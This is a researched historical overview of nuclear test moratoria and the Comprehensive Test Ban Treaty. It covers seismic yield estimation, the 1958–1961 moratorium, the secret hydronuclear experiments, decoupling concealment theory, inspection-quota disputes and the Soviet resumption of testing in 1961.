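# Nuclear test moratoria and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1958 to 2026, and what they suggest about AI agreements

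## What is a nuclear test, and in what ways can a state promise not to carry one out?

A nuclear test is an explosion that a state sets off to learn about a nuclear device, or to show others that it has one. The United States carried out the first in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. By 1996 the world total had passed 2,000. The United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing* counts 1,032 tests by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union, 210 by France, 45 each by Britain and China, and one by India. (The US government counts 1,054 of its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).) States carried out 178 tests in 1962, the busiest year, or roughly one every two days.

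Testing has since almost stopped. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996. India, Pakistan and North Korea have carried out ten tests between them since then. The five states that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have admitted to none, although the United States accuses Russia and China of very small ones. But the CTBT is not in force, and most of this restraint rests on a moratorium, a declared halt that no treaty in force requires. An earlier moratorium among the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began in 1958 and collapsed in 1961.

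### Yield

The yield of an explosion is the energy it releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a million tons. The first nuclear test, in New Mexico in 1945, yielded about 20 kilotons. The largest American test, Castle Bravo in 1954, yielded 15 megatons. The largest test by any country, a Soviet one in 1961, yielded about 50 megatons, or 2,500 times as much as the first.

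Outsiders estimate the yield of an underground test from the strength of its seismic waves. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a technical study from the US National Academies, uses this relation for small explosions in hard rock:

m = 4.45 + log₁₀ Y

In this formula, m is the seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons, so one extra unit of magnitude means ten times the yield. The constant depends on the geology and drops to about 4.05 where rock carries seismic waves poorly. A magnitude of 3.4 therefore implies a yield of about 220 tons in such rock, but about 90 tons where the formula's original constant applies. The formula also assumes that the device sat tightly against the rock. Exploding it in a large cavity instead, a technique called decoupling, weakens the signal.

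### Why states test

States test nuclear weapons mainly to prove new designs, and more ambitious designs need more testing. The National Research Council concluded that a country with enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium could confidently build a simple, bulky fission bomb without any tests. A newcomer would need tests of several kilotons to trust a thermonuclear weapon, in which a fission explosion sets off a much larger fusion one. Even Russia and China would need several such tests before deploying strategic weapons outside the range of designs they have already tested. A test ban therefore mainly limits how advanced an arsenal can become. The United Nations page overstates the effect when it says the CTBT makes it almost impossible for a state without nuclear weapons to develop them, since such a state could still build a crude one.

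A second purpose of testing is safety: checking that a warhead will not produce a nuclear explosion if its chemical explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a fire or a plane crash. Tests can also show whether old warheads still work, though explosions are no longer the usual way to find out. Since 1993 the United States has relied on stockpile stewardship, the maintenance of warheads through simulation, inspection and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2024 the head of the agency responsible said there were "no technical reasons" to test.

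Some tests had little to do with weapon design. In 1946 the US military exploded a bomb underwater in the Marshall Islands to measure the damage to naval vessels, and in 1955 it exploded another at a depth of 600 metres to learn how vulnerable submarines were. Other tests were meant to send a political message. Indian officials quickly stressed that their two tests in May 1998 were military, and Pakistan responded with its own about two weeks later. A government that tests to send a message wants the world to notice, so better detection does not deter it.

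### Air, water and rock

States have carried out nuclear tests in the atmosphere, at very high altitude, underwater and underground. The CTBTO, the Vienna organisation preparing the treaty's monitoring system, counts 1,517 underground tests, about three-quarters of the total. Most of the other 530 took place in the atmosphere.

A nuclear explosion in the open air vaporises the device, along with soil or water if the blast is close enough to the surface. Radioactive residue condenses onto particles, rises with the cloud and comes down as fallout wherever the wind has carried it. Fallout from Castle Bravo contaminated Marshall Islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The drifting debris also makes such a test hard to hide, because radioactive material in the air is the only remote evidence that can show an explosion was nuclear.

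Deep burial removes most of that evidence. If the rock holds, almost no fallout escapes, although some underground tests have "vented" radioactive gas and dust to the surface. An underground test of any size still shakes the ground, but its seismic signal reaches distant instruments among many thousands of others each year, nearly all from earthquakes and some from mine blasts. Showing that a small tremor came from a nuclear device is therefore much harder than detecting fission products in the air.

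### Where the zero-yield line falls

In a fission chain reaction, each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that can split others. If each round of fissions is smaller than the last, the reaction dies out and the material is subcritical. If each round is larger, the material is supercritical and the reaction grows, which in a weapon takes millionths of a second. The zero-yield standard allows experiments that stay subcritical and bans those that become supercritical.

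| Activity | Nuclear yield | Under the zero-yield standard |
|---|---|---|
| Computer simulation, missile flight, chemical explosion | None | Allowed |
| Subcritical experiment | None: any chain reaction dies out | Allowed |
| Hydronuclear experiment | Up to 2 kg of TNT in traditional US usage, up to 100 kg in Russian usage | Banned |
| Low-yield test | From there to about a kiloton | Banned |
| Full test | Kilotons to megatons | Banned |

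Two activities in the table can look like nuclear tests from outside. One is a large chemical explosion. The National Nuclear Security Administration set one off underground in Nevada on 30 September 2026 to improve its detection of small nuclear explosions, according to its *NNSA Conducts Nonproliferation Experiment to Strengthen America’s Nuclear Explosion Detection Capabilities* (2026). The other is a subcritical experiment, in which chemical explosives compress real plutonium, but use too little of it or compress it too weakly to create a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* reports that one in 2004, code-named Armando, compared cast and wrought plutonium. By May 2024 the United States had carried out 34 subcritical experiments since its moratorium began.

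A hydronuclear experiment barely qualifies as a nuclear test. A yield equivalent to 2 kilograms of TNT comes from the fission of about 0.12 milligrams of plutonium, roughly one ten-millionth of the amount fissioned in the Nagasaki bomb. No known remote sensor can reliably detect an explosion that small.

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The zero-yield reading comes from the negotiations, where President Bill Clinton proposed it in August 1995. All five recognised nuclear powers now take the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Power reactors also run on a self-sustaining reaction, but they are not tests, and the US State Department's analysis of the treaty lists them as permitted. The National Research Council was less sure that the five agree, and reported a dispute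 over whether Russia regards hydronuclear experiments as compliant.

The history of both sides gives some reason for that doubt. During the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, American laboratories carried out 46 hydronuclear experiments to settle safety problems in warheads already in production. President Dwight Eisenhower had ruled that these experiments, limited to a yield of about one pound of TNT, were not weapon tests. Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian minister of atomic energy, later classed everything with a yield below one ton as a laboratory experiment and left such shots out of the catalogue of Soviet tests.

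### The ladder of commitment

A state can refrain from testing without making any promise. South Africa had nuclear weapons in the 1980s and, as far as the public record shows, never tested one, although no treaty then barred it from doing so underground. A government in that position can decide privately to start testing, without having to withdraw a statement or notify anyone.

A state can publicly declare a moratorium on its own, as India and Pakistan each did after their tests in 1998. The government can usually withdraw the moratorium with another public announcement. But in 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was legally bound by its public statements that it would stop atmospheric testing. A state can also write a moratorium into its own statutes, so that the legislature must act to end it. The US Congress passed such a law in 1992, but it prohibited underground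 tests after 30 September 1996 unless another country tested after that date, and several have. The American moratorium has since depended on the policy of successive presidents. A president could reverse that policy, though Congress would still control the funding, and the Congressional Research Service puts the preparation time for a test at 24 to 36 months.

With reciprocal declarations, each state refrains from testing on the understanding that the others will too, and they need not sign a common text. Each has a reason not to resume testing, since doing so would free its rivals to do the same. But this also means that one government can end the restraint for everybody. In October 2025, Vladimir Putin said that if others tested, Russia would "respond in kind".

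A state that signs a treaty has not yet agreed to be bound by its terms. The general law of treaties requires it only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and this duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. The executive can often do that alone. The United States and China have both been in this position since they signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996.

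Ratification is the formal act by which a signatory agrees to be bound by a treaty. It normally requires the legislature's involvement, which makes the commitment harder to enter and, in principle, harder to leave. But until a treaty enters into force, its withdrawal rules do not apply, and a state can undo its ratification by domestic means. Russia did this with the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in November 2023, when Putin signed a law that parliament had passed the month before. Russia remains a signatory, so it now has the same status as the United States and China, which have signed the treaty but not ratified it.

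Only a treaty in force binds its parties to everything in it. The CTBT will enter into force when 44 named states have all ratified it, and nine still have not. Its parties could then request on-site inspections of suspicious events, and could leave only by a set procedure, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). A state may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give six months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, among others, and must say what the events are. But the state judges its own reasons, and six months is shorter than the two or three years that the United States would need to prepare a test. In a declaration of September 2025, the treaty's supporters contrasted its "permanent and legally binding effect" with that of moratoria. The treaty would be legally binding,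 but "permanent" is an overstatement because states can withdraw.

A state can make a firmer promise about some kinds of test than about others. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which bans explosions in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, is in force and binds the United States, Russia and Britain. France and China never joined. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, also in force, bars the United States and Russia from testing underground above 150 kilotons. For smaller underground tests, the only restraints on those two governments are their signatures on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and their moratoria.

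### Main episodes, 1958 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1958 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain begin a moratorium |
| 1961 | The Soviet Union resumes testing and the United States follows |
| 5 August 1963 | The same three states sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty |
| 1974 | The United States and the Soviet Union agree the Threshold Test Ban Treaty; India explodes its first device |
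| 1985–1987 | The Soviet Union halts testing alone, then resumes |
| 24 October 1990 | Last Soviet test |
| 26 November 1991 | Last British test |
| 23 September 1992 | Last US test |
| January and July 1996 | Last French and Chinese tests |
| 24 September 1996 | The CTBT opens for signature |
| May 1998 | India and Pakistan test, then declare moratoria |
| 13 October 1999 | The US Senate rejects the CTBT |
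| 2006–2017 | North Korea carries out six tests |
| November 2023 | Russia revokes its ratification of the CTBT |
| October 2025 | President Donald Trump announces an order to start testing "on an equal basis" |
| February 2026 | The United States accuses China of a secret test in June 2020; China denies it |
| October 2026 | The CTBT has 188 signatures and is still not in force |

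## How did the 1958 moratorium begin, and why did it not become a treaty?

The first moratorium grew out of alarm at fallout. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fallout from the Castle Bravo test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, which made the danger widely known, and campaigners in many countries called for a ban. Eisenhower liked the idea early on, largely because he thought testing was ruining his country's reputation. In May 1954 he told the National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that built and tested American bombs,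 wanted to keep testing, and Eisenhower did not overrule them until 1958.

### The Soviet suspension and the Conference of Experts

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was stopping all tests of atomic and hydrogen weapons, and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. The timing suited Moscow because Soviet scientists had just finished one series of tests and the Americans were about to begin another, Hardtack I in the Pacific. Eisenhower complained in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), sent on 8 April, that the Soviet Union promised "in bold headlines" not to test and then added, "in small type", that it might test again if the United States went ahead.

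The United States went ahead with its tests, so the Soviet promise, by its own terms, soon stopped being binding. Moscow's reasons for making it are not obvious, since American weapons were generally better and a halt would have preserved that lead. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study of nuclear cooperation between the superpowers, calls the proposal puzzling. State Department analysts suggested at the time that a test ban offered Moscow a way to keep a fourth country from getting the bomb without giving up much, and would help it turn down China's requests for nuclear weapons.

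Eisenhower's letter also proposed that technicians from both sides work out what controls a ban would need. Khrushchev agreed, and the Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a first-hand account for American intelligence officers, Scoville describes Western scientists arriving with statistics from real explosions and Soviet scientists with theories that made detection look easy. A Soviet Nobel laureate amused the Westerners by saying that some experimental evidence must be faulty because it conflicted with his theories.

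The need to detect underground tests determined the size of the monitoring network. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. Seismologists could therefore rule out an explosion if enough stations around the event clearly recorded the first movement, and the experts settled on at least five. To do this everywhere for explosions of one kiloton, the Western delegation wanted about 650 stations. The Soviets offered 100. The West then suggested designing for five kilotons instead, which it estimated would take 160 to 170 land stations and the Soviets estimated would take 130. Just before the talks ended, the Soviets accepted the Western figure, including 15 to 20 posts on their own soil, each with about 30 specialists.

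The experts concluded that this network would detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton and identify 90 percent of underground ones down to five. Each year, 20 to 100 tremors equivalent to five kilotons or more would still be impossible to classify from a distance. An inspection team would have to visit those sites to look for fresh tunnels, mine shafts and supply roads, and perhaps drill hundreds of feet for radioactive debris. The experts did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when to send a team. Their seismic estimates also rested on very little data, because the United States had conducted only one fully underground test before the conference, a 1.7-kiloton shot called Rainier.

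Scoville took the Soviet bargaining position as a sign that Moscow did not plan to cheat. The Soviets had pressed for a network that could detect a one-kiloton explosion, and a government that planned to cheat, he reasoned, would have welcomed a weaker one. He expected Moscow to denounce an agreement openly rather than risk getting caught violating it secretly. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, said much the same to colleagues that August. Both predictions held up well, since the moratorium ended in 1961 with a public Soviet announcement.

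### The offer of 22 August and the rush to beat it

The day after the experts finished, Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts Proposing Negotiations*, offered to stop American tests for one year from the start of treaty talks, which would open by 31 October. The offer required the other nuclear powers to accept the talks in principle and the Soviet Union to refrain from testing. The halt could be extended only under a treaty, one year at a time, and only if inspection was working and the parties were making progress on "major and substantial" arms control.

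Public relations was a major reason for the offer. In *Telegram Secto 8 From John Foster Dulles at USUN*, the Secretary of State called the public statement "primarily designed to influence world opinion and gain good will". Goodpaster recorded in *Memorandum of Conference with the President* that officials also considered a nine-month halt, but saw that it would look like a pause until the next test series was ready. Britain joined after Eisenhower agreed to meet its request for American weapon design information.

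All three governments used the weeks before the deadline to test as much as they could. In July, Eisenhower was already inclined to let the AEC "tack on" any extra tests it really needed, according to *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (Greene, 1958). After the Pacific series, the Americans set off 37 more explosions in Nevada, in a series called Hardtack II, and stopped on 31 October. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more on 1 and 3 November, after the Geneva talks had begun.

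On 7 November, in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower declared that the Soviet tests relieved the United States of "any obligation under its offer". He kept to the offer anyway, "for the time being", but warned that he would have to reconsider if the Soviet Union did not soon stop testing too. The Soviet Union stopped, and did not test again until September 1961.

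The two Soviet tests in November 1958 do not seem to have breached any agreement, although McDonnell calls them technical breaches of the moratorium agreement. The Soviet government had promised in March to stop testing on the condition that the West did too, and the West tested all summer. In November Eisenhower cited his own condition and a United Nations resolution urging the negotiating states not to test, but he did not accuse Moscow of breaking its word. The moratorium began in practice when he chose to overlook the two tests.

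### The laboratories against the science advisers

Officials in Washington broadly agreed that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons. Hans Bethe, a physicist on the President's Science Advisory Committee, chaired a panel that reported in March 1958 that American weapons would probably lead in nearly every weight class by the end of the year. The science advisers saw this as a reason to stop testing, because a ban would preserve the lead. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, accepted that further testing would narrow the gap but still thought a halt would hurt the United States, because it would cut off weapons already in development. He wanted a halt only as part of wider disarmament with working controls.

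John McCone, who became chairman of the AEC that summer, made the case for those unfinished weapons at a meeting on 8 August 1958. According to the minutes, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *Memorandum of Conversation*, he argued that the armed forces needed warheads that could shoot down missiles and aircraft, and "clean" bombs with little fallout that were small enough for the battlefield. The warhead for the Polaris submarine missile had reached only part of its intended yield. McCone also worried that good scientists would leave the laboratories if they had nothing to test. Bethe countered that November, telling a State Department official that the country already had weapons of "every type in every yield".

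John Foster Dulles sided with the advisers, though regretfully and for different reasons. He told the August meeting that if the United States insisted on testing, it would alienate the governments of Japan and India and those likely to come to power in Britain and Germany. He considered isolation a greater danger than a massive nuclear attack, so long as America could retaliate.

A second quarrel was about cheating. Quarles assumed the Soviets would do anything the monitors could not detect, so he wanted to ban only tests large enough to detect and leave both sides free to conduct smaller ones. Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles as Secretary of State in 1959, would accept an imperfect system that made cheating risky. He even thought some uncertainty might help, because the Soviets would not know exactly what the network could detect. This is a respectable argument, but it would work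 only if senators accepted a treaty that could miss violations, and conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one.

By December 1959 the advisers still had the stronger technical argument. George Kistiakowsky, then Eisenhower's science adviser, reported a panel's finding that no weapon system in development needed immediate tests, except to settle safety questions. Allen Dulles said there was "no evidence whatsoever" of secret Soviet testing, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting*. Neither point was conclusive. Kistiakowsky admitted that the panel had not considered Soviet progress, and in April 1961 Dulles told President John F. Kennedy that detecting a low-yield Soviet test would be a "matter of luck".

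### New data and the big hole

The Hardtack II tests were meant to precede a treaty, but they made one harder to reach. Several were underground, and their seismic records suggested that telling an explosion from an earthquake was harder than the experts had supposed. Air Force analysts also concluded that far more earthquakes than expected were equivalent in size to an explosion of a given yield. In January 1959 James Killian, Kistiakowsky's predecessor, told Eisenhower that the Geneva network could identify underground explosions only above about 20 kilotons, rather than five. When the United States presented these findings at the talks, the Soviet delegation called them a diversion and refused to reopen the experts' report.

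According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation With President Eisenhower*, Dulles told the president that the Soviets would see the American move as bad faith, and that Washington would "object strenuously" if Moscow did the same. The Soviets were also partly right on the substance, because the Air Force had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes "by a significant factor", as Burr and Montford report. Soviet scientists challenged the figures and some Air Force scientists doubted them, but the work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the error.

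The next difficulty was deliberate evasion. Underground testing had begun partly to contain fallout, but Brown and Bethe pointed out in *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground* that it might also be the best way to hide a test. In August 1958, Edward Teller, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and the best-known opponent of a ban, argued that a tester could also muffle the seismic signal. Carson Mark of the rival laboratory at Los Alamos disagreed. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then worked out a theory of how this could be done, which officials called the "Latter hole" or the big hole.

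The idea is fairly simple. When a bomb sits tightly in rock, the blast crushes and permanently shifts the rock around it, and this sends out a strong seismic wave. If the bomb hangs in the middle of a large cavity, the hot gas expands first and presses more gently on the walls. The rock then gives a little and springs back, and much less energy leaves as seismic waves. Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower in July 1959 that the theory allowed a reduction by a factor of 200. On that figure a 100-kiloton explosion would look like one of half a kiloton:

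100 kt ÷ 200 = 0.5 kt

He said that to be sure of finding tests that small, inspectors would have to visit the sites of about 1,715 Soviet tremors a year, a number that included the Air Force's mistake. Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests seemed impossible.

Robert Bacher, a physicist who reviewed for the government whether such a hole could be dug, estimated that a 10-kiloton test would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres, or a sphere some 124 metres across. He put the cost at $2 million to $4 million. Kistiakowsky later quoted $20 million to $50 million for a big hole and asked whether the Soviets would go to the trouble. RAND's *Concealment of Underground Explosions* (1960) reported that experiments called Cowboy had confirmed the decoupling principle, and that a cavity somewhat too small for full decoupling would still weaken the signal considerably.

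In *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky*, Killian proposed telling the Soviets everything about the "big hole" theory, also called decoupling, and testing it jointly with them using nuclear explosions. If they refused, the United States would at least have shown that it wanted the facts. American scientists did present the theory at technical talks in Geneva in late 1959. Eisenhower had expected the Soviets to turn those talks down and was surprised when they accepted. Harold Brown, a physicist who advised the American delegation, wrote that Soviet scientists accepted the theory in private but denied it in the public sessions.

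### Inspectors or spies

Every new doubt about seismology made the Americans ask for more inspection, the concession the Soviet government least wanted to make. Khrushchev complained to the British ambassador that scientists who favoured inspection were trying "to introduce spies". He was franker in his memoirs, where he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion of American motives had a basis, since Eisenhower told his advisers in January 1959 that getting qualified observers inside the Soviet Union would be an advantage in itself.

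At first the Soviets demanded what amounted to a veto over inspections in the commission that would run the treaty, and wanted mostly local staff at the control posts. A state that could block any inspection could test without inspectors catching it. In April 1959 Eisenhower tried to break the deadlock by proposing a ban on atmospheric tests alone, which would require no inspectors on Soviet soil. Khrushchev rejected this but soon suggested giving each side the right to a fixed number of inspections a year without a commission vote, which would make the veto irrelevant. He gave no figure, saying only that "no large number would be necessary". The Soviets later dropped their demand for a veto, and the dispute shifted to the number of inspections.

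### How the promise lapsed

Eisenhower's one-year testing halt was due to end on 31 October 1959. On 26 August the United States extended it to the end of December to avoid cutting the talks short. Two days later the Soviet government promised not to resume testing as long as the United States and Britain refrained. Though conditional, this promise was firmer than anything Washington offered because it had no end date.

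In December Vice President Richard Nixon chaired a meeting on what to do next. Thomas Gates, the new Secretary of Defense, complained that there would always be a summit, a presidential trip or an election to justify putting off testing. Herter wanted to tell the public that the United States had "no present intention" of resuming, while privately renewing the halt week by week. Nixon feared that the weekly renewals could go on forever. But he saw that Eisenhower, who was on a goodwill tour abroad, could not come home as a "prince of peace" and order tests.

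On 29 December, President Eisenhower announced a compromise in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959). The moratorium would expire in two days, and the United States considered itself "free to resume" testing, but it would not do so "without announcing our intention in advance". He also said that weapons research and "laboratory-type experimentation" would continue. In an official draft written the next day, Bankhardt (1959) took this to mean that the United States would not extend the moratorium.

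From January 1960, the halt rested on a Soviet promise not to test unless the West did and an American promise only to give notice before testing. The United States had not said how much notice it would give, so it could have announced a test one day and carried it out the next without breaking its promise. Even so, neither country carried out a full nuclear test for another 20 months. The United States did not test mostly because of the expected reaction abroad and the hope of a treaty.

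### The secret experiments

On 12 January 1960, less than two weeks after the formal moratorium expired, scientists at Los Alamos fired the first of the hydronuclear experiments mentioned earlier. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a Los Alamos report, attributes them to concerns about warhead safety. In older bombs, a mechanism kept the nuclear material wholly or partly apart from the chemical explosive until use. Newer warheads were too compact for this, so safety in an accident depended on the design itself. In June 1959, two Los Alamos designers calculated that several weapons in the stockpile, or about to enter it, might not be safe. The military halted some production and restricted how the weapons were handled.

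The laboratory proposed to approach the danger in small steps, first setting off the explosive with too little plutonium or uranium in the device for a chain reaction, then adding slightly more with each shot. Once the scientists detected a growing number of neutrons, which showed that fission was multiplying, they could work out how the complete warhead would behave. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, asked for assurance that the president understood the full implications. Eisenhower gave the go-ahead in September 1959 and final approval, under the one-pound limit, at the end of December.

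Los Alamos carried out 35 of the experiments, 50 to 100 feet underground, and Livermore carried out a smaller number in Nevada. The largest yield in the first series was about a thousandth of a pound, and the largest at Los Alamos, in June 1961, was four-tenths of a pound. Thorn and Westervelt add that only a few of the experiments reached criticality. Since only the supercritical ones would break today's zero-yield standard, many would be allowed under it.

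Eisenhower has a decent defence that the experiments did not break the wording of his promise. In 1958 he had offered to stop testing "atomic and hydrogen weapons", and no government had defined a test. His statement of 29 December 1959 openly reserved the right to conduct laboratory experiments, and by the time of the first shot he had also declared the moratorium expired. His only remaining pledge was to give notice before resuming weapons tests, and he had ruled that these experiments were not weapons tests.

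His own officials were less comfortable than that defence suggests. At the December meeting, Gates asked whether any release of nuclear energy was "tantamount to weapons testing". McCone opposed doing the experiments under the moratorium because he thought reporters would find out and call them weapons tests, giving the Soviets a propaganda victory. The government prepared an announcement in case of a leak and otherwise kept quiet. Few outsiders knew of the programme until Kistiakowsky wrote about it in a 1976 memoir. McDonnell judges that the shots "at least violated the moratorium's spirit", and the secrecy supports that judgement. A promise to give notice offers little assurance if the state making it can decide in secret what requires notice.

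The safety problem was still real. Los Alamos could fit one weapon with a safer design because a full test before 1958 happened to have proved that it worked. In 1966 a bomber crashed at Palomares in Spain and the explosive in one such bomb detonated, scattering plutonium but producing no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that without the change a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times as likely. A safe version of another weapon had to wait until full testing resumed. This was the laboratories' strongest evidence that a moratorium could leave a country with dangerous weapons it could not fix, although the weapons were new designs that the armed forces had put into service before anyone fully understood them.

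### The near-agreement of 1960

On 11 February 1960 Eisenhower proposed a treaty banning only the tests that monitors could verify. It would prohibit tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which American officials equated with about 20 kilotons. Smaller underground tests would stay legal while the three powers worked together on better detection.

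The Soviets accepted in March, on condition that everyone also stop the smaller tests during the research. They wanted this extra moratorium to last four or five years. McCone and the Pentagon objected to another promise that nobody could verify. But Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, favoured it, and Eisenhower decided that he "could not stand out against some kind of reasonable solution". He agreed to a shorter period (one year according to Burr and Montford, two according to McDonnell) and left the next president to decide whether to continue. Kennedy, then a candidate, wrote to Eisenhower privately that he would honour any moratorium that ran past the end of Eisenhower's term.

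Two questions remained for the summit in Paris that May: how long the smaller tests would stop, and how many inspections each country would accept. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

The U-2 incident is often blamed for the failure, and it did ruin the best chance of a deal and confirm Khrushchev's suspicion that the Americans were eager to look inside his country. But the two sides were further apart than the phrase "near-agreement" implies. Khrushchev had refused to discuss the number of inspections with anyone but other heads of government, so nobody knew how far apart they were on this. The US Senate would also have had to approve any treaty. On 10 May, an Air Force expert startled senior officials by estimating that 22 control posts in the Soviet Union would cost between one and five billion dollars.

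By July 1960 the Americans feared that the Soviets would walk out of the talks, declare their own moratorium and test in secret. Eisenhower refused to issue an ultimatum, but agreed that the United States would go ahead alone with nuclear explosions for seismic research if the Soviets rejected its offers to share them, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*. Nixon, who was running for president, thought September and October would be good months politically for the explosions. Eisenhower left office without carrying out any of them.

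### Twenty inspections or three

In July 1960 the Soviets finally named a number. They would accept three inspections a year, and the United States and Britain wanted 20. Burr and Montford's documents show how the positions moved:

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1959 | Officials discuss 100 a year | "No large number" |
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
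| End of 1962 to 1963 | 8 to 10; Kennedy would consider 6 or even 5 | 2 or 3 |

The American 20 came from a sampling argument. Officials expected about 100 unexplained Soviet tremors a year above the threshold and proposed to inspect a fifth of them. If inspectors choose at random and always recognise a test site, the chance that they catch at least one of n secret tests is

P = 1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

where k is the number of inspections and N the number of unexplained tremors. With 20 inspections out of 100, one secret test runs a 20 percent risk and a series of five runs a 67 percent risk. With three inspections the figures are 3 percent and 14 percent. Good intelligence about where to look would raise these odds, but inspectors would not always find what they were looking for. Brown thought a visit had only a "very small" chance of success.

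Under the formula, the Air Force's mistake also raised the number of inspections needed. If N is really half as large, ten inspections cover the same share of suspicious events as 20 would have under the old estimate. As research corrected the estimate, the Americans could defend a smaller quota, but by then both governments had spent years arguing from the larger one. In late 1961 the Soviets had withdrawn their offer of three inspections and insisted that each country rely on its own instruments. Khrushchev returned to two or three at the end of 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, and he would not go higher.

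Negotiators for a comprehensive ban came close on the number of inspections, with three proposed on one side and five or six on the other, but Kennedy's lower figures depended on an agreement about how inspections would work, which they never reached. Kennedy also had to satisfy the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have defeated a treaty in the Senate. They told him in April 1963 that only energetic testing "in all environments" could keep American weapons superior. Khrushchev was hiding Soviet weakness, which even a few inspectors might have exposed. In the summer of 1963 the negotiators set aside underground tests and agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which required no inspections.

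## Why did the Soviet Union resume testing in 1961, and what followed?

By early July 1961 the Soviet leadership had decided to test again. It announced the decision eight weeks later, and until then its diplomats kept negotiating a ban in Geneva. Khrushchev wanted to put pressure on the West over Berlin, and his generals and weapon designers wanted better bombs. In September he told Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, that Western threats had forced him to resume testing. There had been some threats, but his private remarks that summer make it hard to believe that they forced him.

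### The decision

The American, British and French sectors of Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, whose skilled workers were leaving for the West in growing numbers. Khrushchev planned to sign a peace treaty with East Germany by the end of 1961 and to treat the Western powers' occupation rights in Berlin as finished. The Western powers would then need East German permission to reach their sectors. Kennedy rejected this when the two leaders met in Vienna in June.

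On 5 July Khrushchev described his plans to Chen Yi, a deputy premier of China. In *Record of a Conversation between N. S. Khrushchev and Chen Yi* (1961), a Soviet transcript published in translation by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, he said the party's ruling Presidium had already decided to test. The scientists had not given a date, but he expected them to be ready in six weeks to two months. The government would announce the tests beforehand and "cast the responsibility on the imperialists". He expected the tests to shock pacifists and intellectuals, and thought they would be "a good means of pressure on the West" over Germany. He said they would also produce a bomb one and a half times as effective for the same weight, or a lighter one that could travel several thousand kilometres further.

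Burr and Montford report that the Soviet military and weapon designers had been pressing Khrushchev to end the moratorium. On 26 July he told John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that his scientists had proposed a 100-megaton bomb and said they needed test explosions to build it. According to the Wilson Center's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), he said he had answered that the Americans might start testing and "thereby help us". He also recalled telling Kennedy in Vienna that if the United States began tests, "we will follow you". When he spoke to McCloy, he had known for at least three weeks that the Soviet Union planned to test first.

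Khrushchev announced the decision to the weapons designers that July at a meeting in the Kremlin, where Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of Soviet hydrogen bombs, objected. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* describes him as the only person there to object openly. Sakharov argued that new tests would bring little technical benefit and would damage international security. He had worried about fallout for years, and had calculated that even a "clean" one-megaton bomb would eventually kill 6,600 people through the radioactive carbon it produced. But he obeyed and helped prepare the tests.

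Meanwhile, the Soviet position in Geneva had hardened. The two sides had agreed that one neutral administrator would run the inspection system, but in March 1961 the Soviet delegate demanded three administrators, one Soviet, one Western and one neutral, who would have to agree on everything. In June Khrushchev proposed folding the test ban into talks on general disarmament, which had little chance of succeeding. He explained to Chen Yi that a test ban on its own would let the West put monitoring posts in the Soviet Union and "engage in intelligence".

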